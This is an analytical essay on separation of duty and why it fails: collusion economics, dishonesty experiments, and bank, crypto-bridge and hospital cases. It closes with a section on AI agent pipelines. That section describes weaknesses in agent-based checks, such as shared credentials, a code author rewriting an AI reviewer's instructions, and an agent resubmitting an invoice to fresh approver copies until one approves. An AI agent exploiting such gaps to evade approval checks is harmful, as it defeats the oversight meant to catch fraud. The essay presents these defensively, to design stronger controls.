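Clark and Wilson wrote in 1987 that separation of duty works except when employees collude, and that auditors therefore usually certify a system only on the assumption that nobody colluded. They recognised that this assumption might seem risky, but thought separation of duty had proved very effective against fraud in practice.

In the chair fraud, the clerk needs only one false delivery record from the dock worker, so the company's remaining protection is how hard it is to get the dock worker to agree.

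### How often people collude

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Costliest quarter lost at least |
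|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

Many of these frauds did not require anyone to defeat a separation of duties. Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A buyer who splits the proceeds of inflated invoices with a supplier has an accomplice outside the company, but may still need an honest colleague to approve the payments. If the 48% also holds as a share of collusive cases, employees colluded with one another in about a quarter of all the frauds. Some of these may not have involved a maker and a checker either, as when two warehouse workers steal stock together.

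The survey cannot show how common collusion is among all frauds. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. If an investigator handled three solo frauds of $55,000 each and one $125,000 fraud by a pair, they would report only the fraud by the pair, so a collusion rate of 25% would appear in the survey as 100%. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds. Colluders may hide their frauds better, but each extra person might talk, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey.

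The losses are also hard to interpret, because collusion may let people steal more, or a large theft may need more people. As a rough guide, the median loss for a pair works out to $62,500 per person, only slightly more than the $55,000 for a person acting alone.

### What an accomplice costs

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed collusion between a worker and the supervisor who reports on that worker to an owner. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the two, a fixed wage for the supervisor is enough, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both do better when the supervisor understates the faults and the worker shares the gain. If the owner can observe only that the parts arrived, the supervisor's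 reports are worthless, and the owner would do better without a supervisor.

Tirole thought most of these hidden rewards are not money. As evidence that such coalitions form, he cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that foremen in a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

The same reasoning gives a condition for bribing a checker. Suppose a maker gains G from a false payment if the checker approves it. Each of them then has a probability q of being caught and paying a penalty F, an expected loss of qF. If the checker instead reports the maker's offer, the company pays the checker a reward R.

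The checker gains by accepting a bribe B only if B − qF is at least R, so the bribe must be at least qF + R. The maker gains only if G − B − qF is at least zero, so the bribe can be at most G − qF. Some bribe suits both of them only if

G ≥ 2qF + R.

Suppose the fraud gains G = $100,000, and each party has a q = 20% chance of being caught and paying a penalty of F = $150,000. Each then expects to lose $30,000. With no reward for reporting a bribe, any bribe between $30,000 and $70,000 leaves both better off. A reward of $20,000 raises the minimum bribe to $50,000, and a reward above $40,000 leaves no bribe that both would accept.

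Each additional checker the maker must bribe adds qF + R to the right-hand side. With no reward, the fraud is still worthwhile with two checkers, since 3qF is $90,000, but not with three, since 4qF is $120,000.

The condition has several limits:

- A fixed reward does little against a large fraud. If G is $1 million, the reward would have to exceed $940,000. The company should also compare the reward with everything the pair could steal over time, since a maker who takes $10,000 a month gains $120,000 in a year.
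- The maker can still give up the plan at no cost. If the checker has already discovered the fraud, a report would cost the maker the $100,000 and bring a certain penalty of $150,000. The maker would then pay up to $220,000 for silence, and the reward would have to exceed $190,000.
- Both face the same penalty. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, separate bribes for a false report from payments made in advance so that a supervisor stops monitoring. A checker who never opened the file can plead carelessness. If the penalty for carelessness is only $20,000, the checker expects to lose $4,000 instead of $30,000, and the reward needed rises from $40,000 to $66,000.

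The maker also has to find a willing checker. Suppose a checker who refuses will report the offer, and the maker will lose a job worth $60,000. With no reward for reporting, the maker can offer the minimum bribe of $30,000 and expect to keep $40,000 after allowing for the penalty. Asking is worthwhile only if the checker is more than 60% likely to accept. A reward of $20,000 is too small to rule out a bribe, but it halves what the maker can expect to keep and raises the required probability to 75%. Few people could be that sure of a stranger, so a maker is more likely to approach a friend, a relative or a colleague of many years.

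### Pairs in the laboratory

In this calculation a second person can only make fraud less attractive. Some experiments suggest that people may also lie more readily in company.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then did the same. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and a computer chose one round to pay.

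Honest players would match in about 17% of rounds (one in six). The pairs reported matches about 82% of the time, 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. That is about 489% of the honest rate, not 489% higher, as the paper's abstract states. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

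*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. Groups lied more when the stakes were high and when their lies hurt nobody else. In games with several rounds, people lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on. Groups also lied more in laboratories than in field studies, so the results may not apply to a payments office.

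The analysis draws on 21 tasks, but 78% of the 87,771 decisions come from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's dice game. None of the tasks punished lying, so F and R in the inequality were both zero. The second player in the dice game is also not much like a checker, because that player earns money only by agreeing.

One of the 21 tasks resembles a bribed approval more closely than the others. Thielmann and colleagues let one player claim to have rolled a target number and offer part of the winnings to a second player, who then checked whether the claim was true and received the money only if they approved it. Only 288 people played this game.

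Other researchers have tested two-person control, which they call the "four-eyes principle". Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) found that the rule increased corrupt behaviour in a standard corruption game. In the messages that team members exchanged, the wish to maximise their own profit dominated the discussion and crowded out concern for others. Communication may not be the main cause of the increase, though. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), a student experiment with two potential bribe-takers and one briber, found that letting people communicate had no significant effect.

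Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the people offering bribes. The rule made no difference when participants played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. These experiments differ both in whether the rule helped and in which side of the bribe it applied to.

The most plausible reason for the bad results is that the second person shared the first one's interests. Two officials who both profit from a bribe are more like accomplices than a maker and a checker, because they have none of the conflicting motives that Clark and Wilson wanted between separated people.

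An experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries supports this explanation. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) added a monitor who could report and penalise bribery. Bribery fell substantially because people expected the monitor to expose them.

A checker may go easy on colleagues even if nobody offers a bribe. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave people a chance to cheat when reporting their performance to a leader, who could choose whether to verify the report. People thought leaders who verified less often were more moral, competent and trustworthy, and entrusted more money to them in a later game. A lenient approver therefore earns goodwill that the company cannot see, which is a good example of the hidden rewards in Tirole's theory.

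### Punjab National Bank

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, told the stock exchanges that it had found about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. They involved letters of undertaking, in which a bank guarantees a customer's loan from another bank. The main customers were companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi, who has denied wrongdoing.

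Before issuing such a letter, the branch should have checked that the customer had an approved credit limit or had deposited enough cash to cover the loan. It should also have recorded the guarantee in the bank's main accounting system. A maker and a checker would then send the guarantee to the lending bank over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages.

According to the bank's complaint and the police investigation, staff sent the messages without taking a deposit or recording the guarantees. The bank's SWIFT terminal was not connected to its accounting system, so the debt did not appear in its accounts. The overseas branches of other Indian banks received a genuine message from Punjab National Bank and lent the money. New letters helped to repay earlier loans, so the lenders did not complain.

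The police arrested a retired deputy manager and a clerk who had worked with him on the messages. If the accusations are true, the two people whose job was to check each other colluded. Indian newspapers also reported that staff had shared passwords, which would mean some approvals involved only one person.

The deputy manager had worked in the same department for about seven years, although the bank was supposed to move staff more often. He retired in May 2017. The following January, the companies asked for more letters, and his successors demanded a full cash deposit. The companies objected that they had never needed one. The staff searched the accounting system for the earlier letters and found none.

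The sums were too large for any plausible reward to have prevented a bribe. Other controls might have stopped the fraud much sooner. If the branch had been able to send a SWIFT message only after the accounting system had recorded the guarantee, the pair would have had to enter the debt where others could see it. The Reserve Bank of India soon ordered banks to connect SWIFT to their accounting systems. A daily comparison of SWIFT messages with the accounts, by someone outside the branch, would have had a similar effect.

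### Making collusion harder

#### Choosing the checker at random

Clark and Wilson suggested selecting people at random for each operation, so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". Suppose Frank enters payments and Grace, one of ten approvers, has agreed to help him steal. If the system picks an approver at random, a false payment has a 10% chance of reaching Grace and a 90% chance of reaching someone who might report it.

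Frank can defeat random selection of the approver if he learns who was picked and can withdraw the payment, because he can resubmit it until the system picks Grace. This takes ten attempts on average. The system should therefore choose the approver only after Frank has submitted the payment, and send any resubmitted version to the same person. An auditor could also look for makers who withdraw many payments.

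Frank could instead recruit more approvers. He needs five of the ten for an even chance of success. If each is 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five agree is only about 33%.

Random selection is much weaker in a small office, where Grace may be one of only two approvers. It also means that payments may be approved by people who don't know the supplier and may miss mistakes a regular approver would notice.

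#### Rotation

Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret agreements, because each can return favours later. He thought this explained why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. In line with this argument, Leib and colleagues found that lying increased over repeated rounds, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found that repetition reduced bribes.

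ACFE surveyed only organisations that had suffered fraud, and 27% of them had job rotation or compulsory holidays. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and their frauds lasted a median of 8 months instead of 12. This is weak evidence that rotation itself reduces losses, because large organisations adopt these measures more often than those with fewer than 100 employees (32% against 8%) and probably have other controls as well. The survey also cannot show whether rotation prevents fraud, because it included no organisations that had avoided it.

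At Punjab National Bank, the change of staff exposed the missing records only after the deputy manager retired. A rotation rule does little if managers can keep exempting someone who seems indispensable.

#### Rewards for reporting

Rewards appear to have a large effect in the inequality but a smaller one in the survey. The 14% of victim organizations that offered rewards had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $108,000 for the rest, although the frauds against them ended four months sooner. These figures have the same weaknesses as the figures for rotation. They also combine rewards of all sizes, and a $500 bonus would hardly affect a $100,000 fraud.

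A large reward can also tempt a checker to make false accusations, or to encourage a maker to offer a bribe so that the checker can report it. The company should pay only after an investigation has confirmed the report. If the reward is a share of the loss, a checker may wait for the loss to grow before reporting it.

Leib suggests forgiving people who confess to a fraud they took part in. Without forgiveness, a checker who has taken a bribe faces the full $150,000 penalty for confessing and an expected penalty of $30,000 for staying silent, so the checker stays silent. If the company forgives those who confess, confessing costs the checker nothing, while silence still costs an expected $30,000. The maker can then no longer rely on the checker's silence and may have to keep paying for it. Forgiveness might also encourage some people to take part in fraud because they know they can escape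 punishment later, so those who confess should probably not be allowed to keep the bribe.

#### Two fixed teams

Nash and Poland describe a payment device from the late 1980s, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, that made it harder for two people to collude. It was a sealed, hand-held unit that banks used to protect instructions sent by telex, fax or telephone. A clerk entered an instruction, and two officers checked it on the screen and approved it with their passwords. The device then used a secret key to calculate an eight-digit code from the instruction. The receiving branch could recalculate the code to confirm who had sent the instruction and that nobody had changed it.

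The device recognised up to twelve officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Every instruction needed one approval from each team, so two officers from the same team could not approve it together. If each team had six members, only 36 of the 66 possible pairs could authorise a payment.

Each morning, two managers activated one or two officers from each team. Suppose Grace, on the Green team, and Helen, on the Yellow team, have agreed to approve false payments. If the managers choose one officer from each team at random, Grace and Helen are both active on only one day in 36. If they choose two from each team, this rises to one day in nine. The limit of two active officers per team matters because the pair could act every day if all twelve officers were active.

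The protection weakens if the choice is predictable, since Grace and Helen can wait for their day. Choosing at random each morning would also be weaker than choosing at random for each payment, because everyone may know who is on duty by the time a clerk enters an instruction.

The managers had the most power to defeat the device. The manufacturer suggested that in a small branch a manager could also act as an authorising officer by holding two identities. If both managers did this, one as Green and one as Yellow, they could activate themselves as officers every morning and approve any payment. They would not need a clerk either, because the device did not require a password to enter an instruction. Nash and Poland assumed that banks accepted this arrangement because other controls in a small branch would make it impossible to hide such a switch of roles. The device also recorded each instruction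 and the names of the officers who approved it, so an auditor who knew that two names belonged to one person could find the problem, but only after the payment had been made.

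## Failures without collusion

Separation of duty can also fail when nobody conspires. A company may separate the steps in policy but not in practice, or it may separate them properly but give every actor the same false information.

### Barings: a trader in charge of his own paperwork

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of trading at one subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. Nick Leeson had joined the subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorised to arbitrage futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. This meant buying futures on one of two exchanges, Singapore or Osaka, and selling matching ones on the other, so that a general rise or fall in prices would cost the bank nothing. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid his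 losses in secret accounts.

A trading firm normally separates its front office, which makes trades, from its back office, which processes them. The back office checks the firm's books against the exchange's records and pays the exchange deposits, called margin, to cover possible losses. Suppose a trader reports buying 1,000 contracts in Osaka and selling 1,000 in Singapore, but has sold none. The Singapore exchange has no record of a sale, and a back-office clerk who doesn't work for the trader will ask why. At Barings, Leeson ran both the trading and the back office. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) describes how he could trade without authority and then alter the number and details of the trades, so that managers in London saw nothing wrong.

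Separation of duty assumes that different actors hold the permissions, but Barings knew that Leeson controlled both trading and the back office. Its internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but the bank did not make the change. By the end of that year he had lost more than £200 million, which might not have ruined a group with about £350 million of recorded capital. Two months later the losses were £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing out his positions.

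Removing Leeson's control of the back office might not have been enough. He was the general manager, so a clerk who reported to him could have been a second actor only in name. The clerk would have needed to report to someone in London, or at least to someone else in Singapore.

Leeson also relied on other staff in London to send the money he needed for margin. The official inquiry published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament. According to Hansard (1995), London advanced the money with no independent check on whether the requests were valid, and nobody tried to match them to known trades. Managers believed they were lending the money to clients, but did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million.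 The staff who sent the money could have refused, and had the figures to justify a refusal, but the separation did no good because nobody used those figures.

The Singapore subsidiary's outside auditors had judged its controls satisfactory, a conclusion that Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of separation there. (The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles kept some of the evidence in Singapore.)

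### Société Générale: two names and one decision

The French bank Société Générale had the separation that Barings lacked. Its traders made trades, and an operations division that did not report to them recorded, checked and settled those trades. Even so, in January 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion through positions that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden.

Kerviel's group of traders had a limit of €125 million on its net position, which is what remains after purchases and sales cancel out. In October 2007 he alone had bet about €30 billion on a fall in share indices. He hid such bets by entering fictitious trades of the same size in the opposite direction, which brought the recorded net position close to zero. He also used fictitious trades to hide profits. In March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which reduced his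 apparent profit by €22.7 million without changing his position.

A fictitious trade has no buyer or seller to confirm it, so Jérôme Kerviel had to cancel each one before anybody asked for confirmation. He often chose trades that would start weeks later, which banks confirm only a few days beforehand, or trades with a subsidiary of the bank, which staff checked only once a month. When a check was due, he cancelled the trade and entered another. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, counts 947 fictitious trades that hid positions and 115 pairs of them that hid profits.

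#### The passwords

One person can act as two by using a colleague's identity, and Société Générale at first alleged that Kerviel had done this. Its *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) stated that he had misappropriated other people's access codes to cancel some of the trades. The bank's complaint to the prosecutors also alleged that he had taken over the access of someone in the middle office, the part of the operations division that works most closely with traders. Four months later, the inspectors reported that they had found no use of anyone's identity without that person's knowledge.

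Société Générale's trading software had a function for correcting errors in the daily valuation of trades. The bank's rules reserved it for trading assistants, who worked in the middle office, but the software did not stop traders from using it. Inspectors identified at least nine corrections that hid Jérôme Kerviel's profits. Corrections rarely exceeded €1 million, but one of Kerviel's was for nearly €1.5 billion.

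The other weakness was Kerviel's own trading assistant, who entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The assistant belonged to the operations division, and the assistant's duties included the first checks on the trader. Kerviel told investigators that he had asked for these entries and that the assistant must have understood their purpose. The assistant denied deliberate involvement. The inspectors reported signs of collusion but could not interview the assistant because of the criminal investigation, so they left the question to the courts. According to the Paris trial court's judgment (Tribunal de grande instance, 2010), the investigating judges placed the assistant under formal investigation for complicity, and the case against the assistant ended without a trial.

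Separation of duty can fail here without collusion. Part of an assistant's job was to enter trades at the trader's request, and an assistant who does this every day may not question each one. The bank's records then contain two genuine names, although only one person made the decision. Personal passwords would not have prevented this, since they identify who typed an entry but not who requested it.

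#### Asking the trader about the trader

When checkers noticed something odd, they usually asked Kerviel. In July 2007 the middle office asked the assistant to explain a discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged, so the explanation seemed to come from an independent division but was the trader's own. In November, the German exchange Eurex sent Société Générale questions about his trading, and the bank's compliance staff based their reply on what he told them. He also forged seven emails to support his answers.

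The inspectors found that the checkers had mostly followed their procedures. Those procedures seldom required them to look further once they had an answer, and none covered cancelled or modified trades. A banking regulator later fined the bank €4 million, partly because the units that made trades were not strictly independent of the units that validated them.

A copy of the data that Kerviel could not change finally exposed him. On 7 January 2008, the bank's risk staff saw an enormous exposure to a small German broker. One colleague asked him about it and later admitted to not understanding his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared, and the risk staff considered the problem solved. But another department, which calculated how much capital the bank needed, was using data from 8 January, which still included the trades. Its first results, on 15 January, were far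 too high, and its staff kept asking questions.

Kerviel said that the real counterparty was a large bank, and forged an email to prove it. On Saturday 19 January, his managers asked the bank, which did not recognise the trades. A week of questions to Kerviel had not settled the matter, but one enquiry to somebody outside his control did. He had traded about another €11 billion of futures on 17 and 18 January, while colleagues were still asking him to explain the old trades.

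The case therefore breaks two premises. Kerviel held a permission meant for the people who checked him, and the checkers could not see what was wrong because he supplied much of their evidence. (An appeal court convicted him in 2012 of breach of trust, fraudulently entering data in a computer system, forgery and using forged documents. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for such cases, partly overturned the ruling, on damages and not on his guilt.)

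### Ronin: nine keys and one owner

A k-of-n rule can fail in the same way as a company's list of approvers if one holder controls several of the keys in practice. The games company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers), for its game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge" that held their deposits. Nine computers called validators had keys to the bridge, and any withdrawal needed signatures from five.

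On 23 March 2022, thieves used five keys to make two withdrawals worth about $620 million in all. Sky Mavis, which described the theft in *Community Alert* (2022), ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation of people who held the game's tokens. In November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because the network was very busy. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When the thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems three months later, they could produce all five signatures.

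To illustrate how much protection had been lost, suppose that thieves have a 2% chance of getting into any one organisation's systems, independently of the others.

| Who controls the nine keys | Chance that thieves can produce five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine organisations with one key each | About 1 in 2.7 million |
| One company with four keys, five others with one each | About 1 in 520 |
| The same, but the company may also sign for one of the others | About 1 in 50 |

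The software enforced the same 5-of-9 rule in all three rows. In the last row, the rule is no better than a single key, because anyone who gets into the company can meet it alone. Most of the protection is already lost when one company holds four keys, even if nobody signs for anybody else.

The premise that failed was again that different actors hold the permissions, although the software never registered fewer than nine.

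Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement from five signatures to eight. Thieves who controlled the company's four keys would now need four of the other five. But the bridge also stops whenever two validators are unavailable, so a power cut at Sky Mavis alone would stop it. Spreading the keys among more organisations would have addressed the cause more directly.

Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, on 29 March, after a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether from the Ronin bridge. Daily reconciliation of the bridge's holdings against what it owed users would have revealed the gap within a day, though it probably would not have recovered the money.

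### Bybit: every signer saw the same false screen

Separate custody of keys does not help if every key holder believes the same false statement. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion of ether in a single theft. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, as it had done with the Ronin theft.

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several people's signatures. During a routine transfer to another wallet used for daily business, the signers' screens showed the transfer they expected, with the correct address. But the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet, which gave the thieves control of everything in it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, explained this publicly the same day.

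Several people, each with a separate key, honestly approved a transaction that none of them had seen, so nobody had to steal a key or bribe a signer. Their separate devices did display information about the message, but in a technical form that was hard for a person to check.

Separation of duty assumes that the actors rarely go wrong together, and that assumption fails here. Suppose the shared screen is false once in 1,000 transactions and that, when it is correct, each signer independently overlooks a bad transaction 1% of the time. With one signer, about 1.1% of bad transactions get through. With three, the chance that they all overlook a bad transaction on a correct screen falls to one in a million, but a false screen would still get one past all three once in 1,000 times. Ten signers would do almost no better than three. In the terms used earlier, the signers' errors are almost perfectly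 correlated when the screen is wrong.

An attacker who controls the screen will show a false picture exactly when it matters, so the figure of one in 1,000 is useful only for accidental faults.

Kerviel's checkers had a weaker form of the same problem, because they could have asked other sources and eventually did ask one. Bybit's signers would have needed a second program, from a different supplier and on a different computer, to translate the message into plain language before they signed. Software could also refuse any message that did more than move money to a known address, even if the signers had approved it.

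### Checkers who do not check

Even with separate permissions and keys and good information, the second actor may not check carefully. Hospitals are a good place to study this because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and researchers can compare each dose with the prescription and count the mistakes.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study of the practice and found 13. Ten were observational and three were randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. The reviewers judged only three of the 13 to be of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked. In the studies that measured this, the rate ranged from 52% to 97% of doses.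 No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to show that two checks are better than one, which does not mean that the second check is useless. Only three studies made the distinction most important to the argument here, between independent checks, where the second nurse works out the answer alone, and primed checks, where the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

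Westbrook, Li and colleagues examined this point in a larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

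Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Kind of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An inspector who looked only for two signatures would have found excellent compliance. Yet errors were not significantly less common where nurses had made the required double check. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the study cannot rule out a useful benefit from primed checks. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work.

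The results were different for the other 1,577 doses, which policy did not require nurses to double-check. Nurses double-checked 416 of them anyway, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. One possible reason is that people who ask for a second opinion care more about what the checker finds than people who are required to get a signature. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The results therefore don't show that hospitals should make all checks voluntary.

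Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. This is a lot of time for a check in which one nurse mostly confirms what the other has just said.

#### Relying on the other person

A checker may also relax because somebody else is checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had participants monitor an automated system while they worked on other tasks, either alone or knowing that a partner was monitoring it too. Those with a partner checked the automation less, and the second person helped much less than if the two had worked independently. Psychologists call this social loafing. The effect may be smaller in a power station, because a missed fault in a laboratory harms nobody.

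Reduced effort can quickly cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose one person alone would miss 10% of faults. Two people who are just as careful, and whose lapses are independent, would together miss only 1%. If each relaxes enough to miss 30%, the pair misses 9%, so the company pays two people instead of one to catch one more fault in a hundred. If each misses more than about 32%, the pair does worse than one careful person alone.

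Adding a second actor can make the first less careful. If both people relax, they can catch no more errors together than one did alone, even if they notice different things and their lapses are independent, unlike those of signers who share a screen. The argument for a second actor assumed that the first one's error rate would stay the same.

### When extra guards make a site less safe

Sagan's warning about hiring more guards at nuclear sites depends on this change in behaviour as well as on the risk, mentioned earlier, that a new guard is working for the attackers. He argued that guards may leave the work to one another, and that an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks. These problems could make a larger force worse than a smaller one, but only under certain conditions.

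Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of attacking a site in a given year, and each guard independently fails to stop them 30% of the time. One guard in 1,000 secretly works for the attackers and can let them in without help. With n guards, the risk from outsiders is 10% × 0.3ⁿ, while the risk from insiders is about n × 0.1%.

| Guards | Risk from outsiders | Risk from insiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
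| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.3% | 0.57% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 0.48% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.61% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Adding guards makes the site safer up to the fourth guard and more dangerous after that. Each new guard adds about the same risk from insiders but can remove only part of the remaining risk from outsiders, which soon becomes tiny.

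So Sagan's argument depends on how good the existing force is. At a site with one guard, adding a second cuts the risk by almost two thirds, and worrying about infiltration would be a mistake. The argument also holds only if a single guard can do the damage, so Bunn's two-person rule largely answers it.

If the four guards rely on one another so much that each misses 60% of attacks, the total risk in the table rises to about 1.7%, higher than for two alert guards. A two-person rule does not stop people from relying on one another, and may encourage it if both do the same job.

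### Testing whether the separation is real

A company can look for these failures before they cause losses, but it should not start with a list of job titles. To check permissions, it can log in with a trader's account and try to use the functions reserved for assistants. At Société Générale, this test would have exposed the open correction function at once. The test should also cover rights to act on somebody else's behalf, and those rights should expire automatically. If Axie DAO's permission had lasted only a month, the thieves would have had four signatures instead of five.

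Personal credentials stop people from acting under a colleague's name, as they can when staff lend one another passwords. When an assistant enters what a trader dictates, the system should record both people. Nash and Poland's label could hold the second name in one extra space. Neither person could then validate the entry, and a check by the trader's own assistant would no longer count as independent.

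A company that splits keys should count how many organisations, computers or administrators a thief would have to compromise to get enough keys, which for Ronin was one.

A second source of information must be one that the first actor cannot edit. A checker confirming a trade should look up the other bank's telephone number independently rather than take it from the email being checked. The checker should also work from a copy of the records made before anyone knew there would be questions, as the capital department did by accident in January 2008. That copy should include cancelled entries, because people who want to hide an entry have good reason to cancel it.

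It is harder to tell whether approvers are doing their checks, because an approver who reads every invoice and one who reads none produce the same signatures when all the invoices are correct. One sign is how often they refuse a payment. If about 1% of payments are wrong, 5,000 payments should include about 50 bad ones, so an approver who passed all 5,000 was either very lucky or not checking them.

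The company can also insert false invoices and count how many the approver catches, provided that another control stops the company from paying them. An approver who catches all of 20 false invoices could still have a miss rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the approver would have to catch about 300 in a row. A company that can't run such a large test can still find the worst approvers with a few false invoices, because somebody who approves without reading will probably miss the first one.

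## When two AI agents count as different actors

An AI agent's language model works in a loop, carrying out one action through a tool and using the result to choose the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise them and save the summary in a file. A pipeline is a sequence of agents in which each works on what the previous one passed on. In a purchasing department, one agent might order goods, another match deliveries to invoices, and a third approve payments.

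Whether these three agents separate the duties depends on how they differ. Two employees differ in many ways, since each has a password, a memory, a manager and a job to lose. A company can copy an agent in seconds and separately choose each copy's account, instructions and read access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that tasks can share one model and still differ in identity and permissions. Two models can also work through one account.

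A second approval can be worthless if it comes from a copy of the first approver. If any two of ten independent people must agree to a payment, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.43%. Suppose the ten are instead copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it approve false payments. Either all ten copies have the flaw or none do, so the risk is 1%, the same as if one copy could approve alone. Real copies are not quite this alike, because they may read different documents and, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

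### How two agents can differ

Separate credentials and owners affect who can complete a task, while instructions, context, models and sources of information affect whether the checking agent will notice a problem.

Two AI agents need at least separate credentials to count as different actors. If the ordering agent and the paying agent share an account, the payment system cannot tell them apart, so it cannot stop either from doing the other's step. Leeson could similarly both make and settle trades at Barings. GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* describes a milder problem in which two AI features share an account, so the same user may appear to have both created and reviewed a code change.

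The two agents also must not have access to each other's credentials. If both run on one computer and the ordering agent can read the file that holds the paying agent's password, the company's two accounts count as one actor. Ronin had this weakness when Sky Mavis could sign for Axie DAO.

Separate instructions are the closest equivalent for agents to the conflicting motives that Clark and Wilson wanted between people. An agent told to get a delivery out by Friday has a reason to accept a doubtful invoice, while an agent told to look for invoices that match no delivery does not. This guards against a checker that only helps the maker finish, as the second player did in the dice experiments.

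It matters who can edit those instructions. Copilot, an AI assistant from the code-hosting service GitHub, can both write and review code. When it reviews a change, it reads the project's instructions for reviewers from the branch that contains the change, according to GitHub. This lets programmers test new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets whoever writes a change rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same change.

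An agent's context is the text its model works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has read. If the paying agent receives the ordering agent's whole conversation, it starts from the conclusion that the supplier is reliable and the price is fair. This is the same problem as the primed check in the hospital studies. A company can avoid it more easily with agents than a hospital can with nurses, because the company can start a fresh copy of the agent and show it only the order, the delivery record and the invoice.

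A fresh copy also has no record of earlier refusals. Suppose each fresh copy of an approving agent has an independent 1% chance of approving a false invoice. An ordering agent that submits the invoice to 100 fresh copies has a 63% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The payment system should therefore record refusals as well as approvals, for example in an extra space on Nash and Poland's label, and send refused invoices to a person.

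Using different models guards against a fault that all copies of one model share, much as running the DC-10's hydraulic lines along separate routes would have guarded against damage in one place. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different errors. A company may not be able to choose a reviewing model that differs from the one that wrote the code. GitHub, for example, uses its own mix of models for Copilot's reviews and does not let customers switch them.

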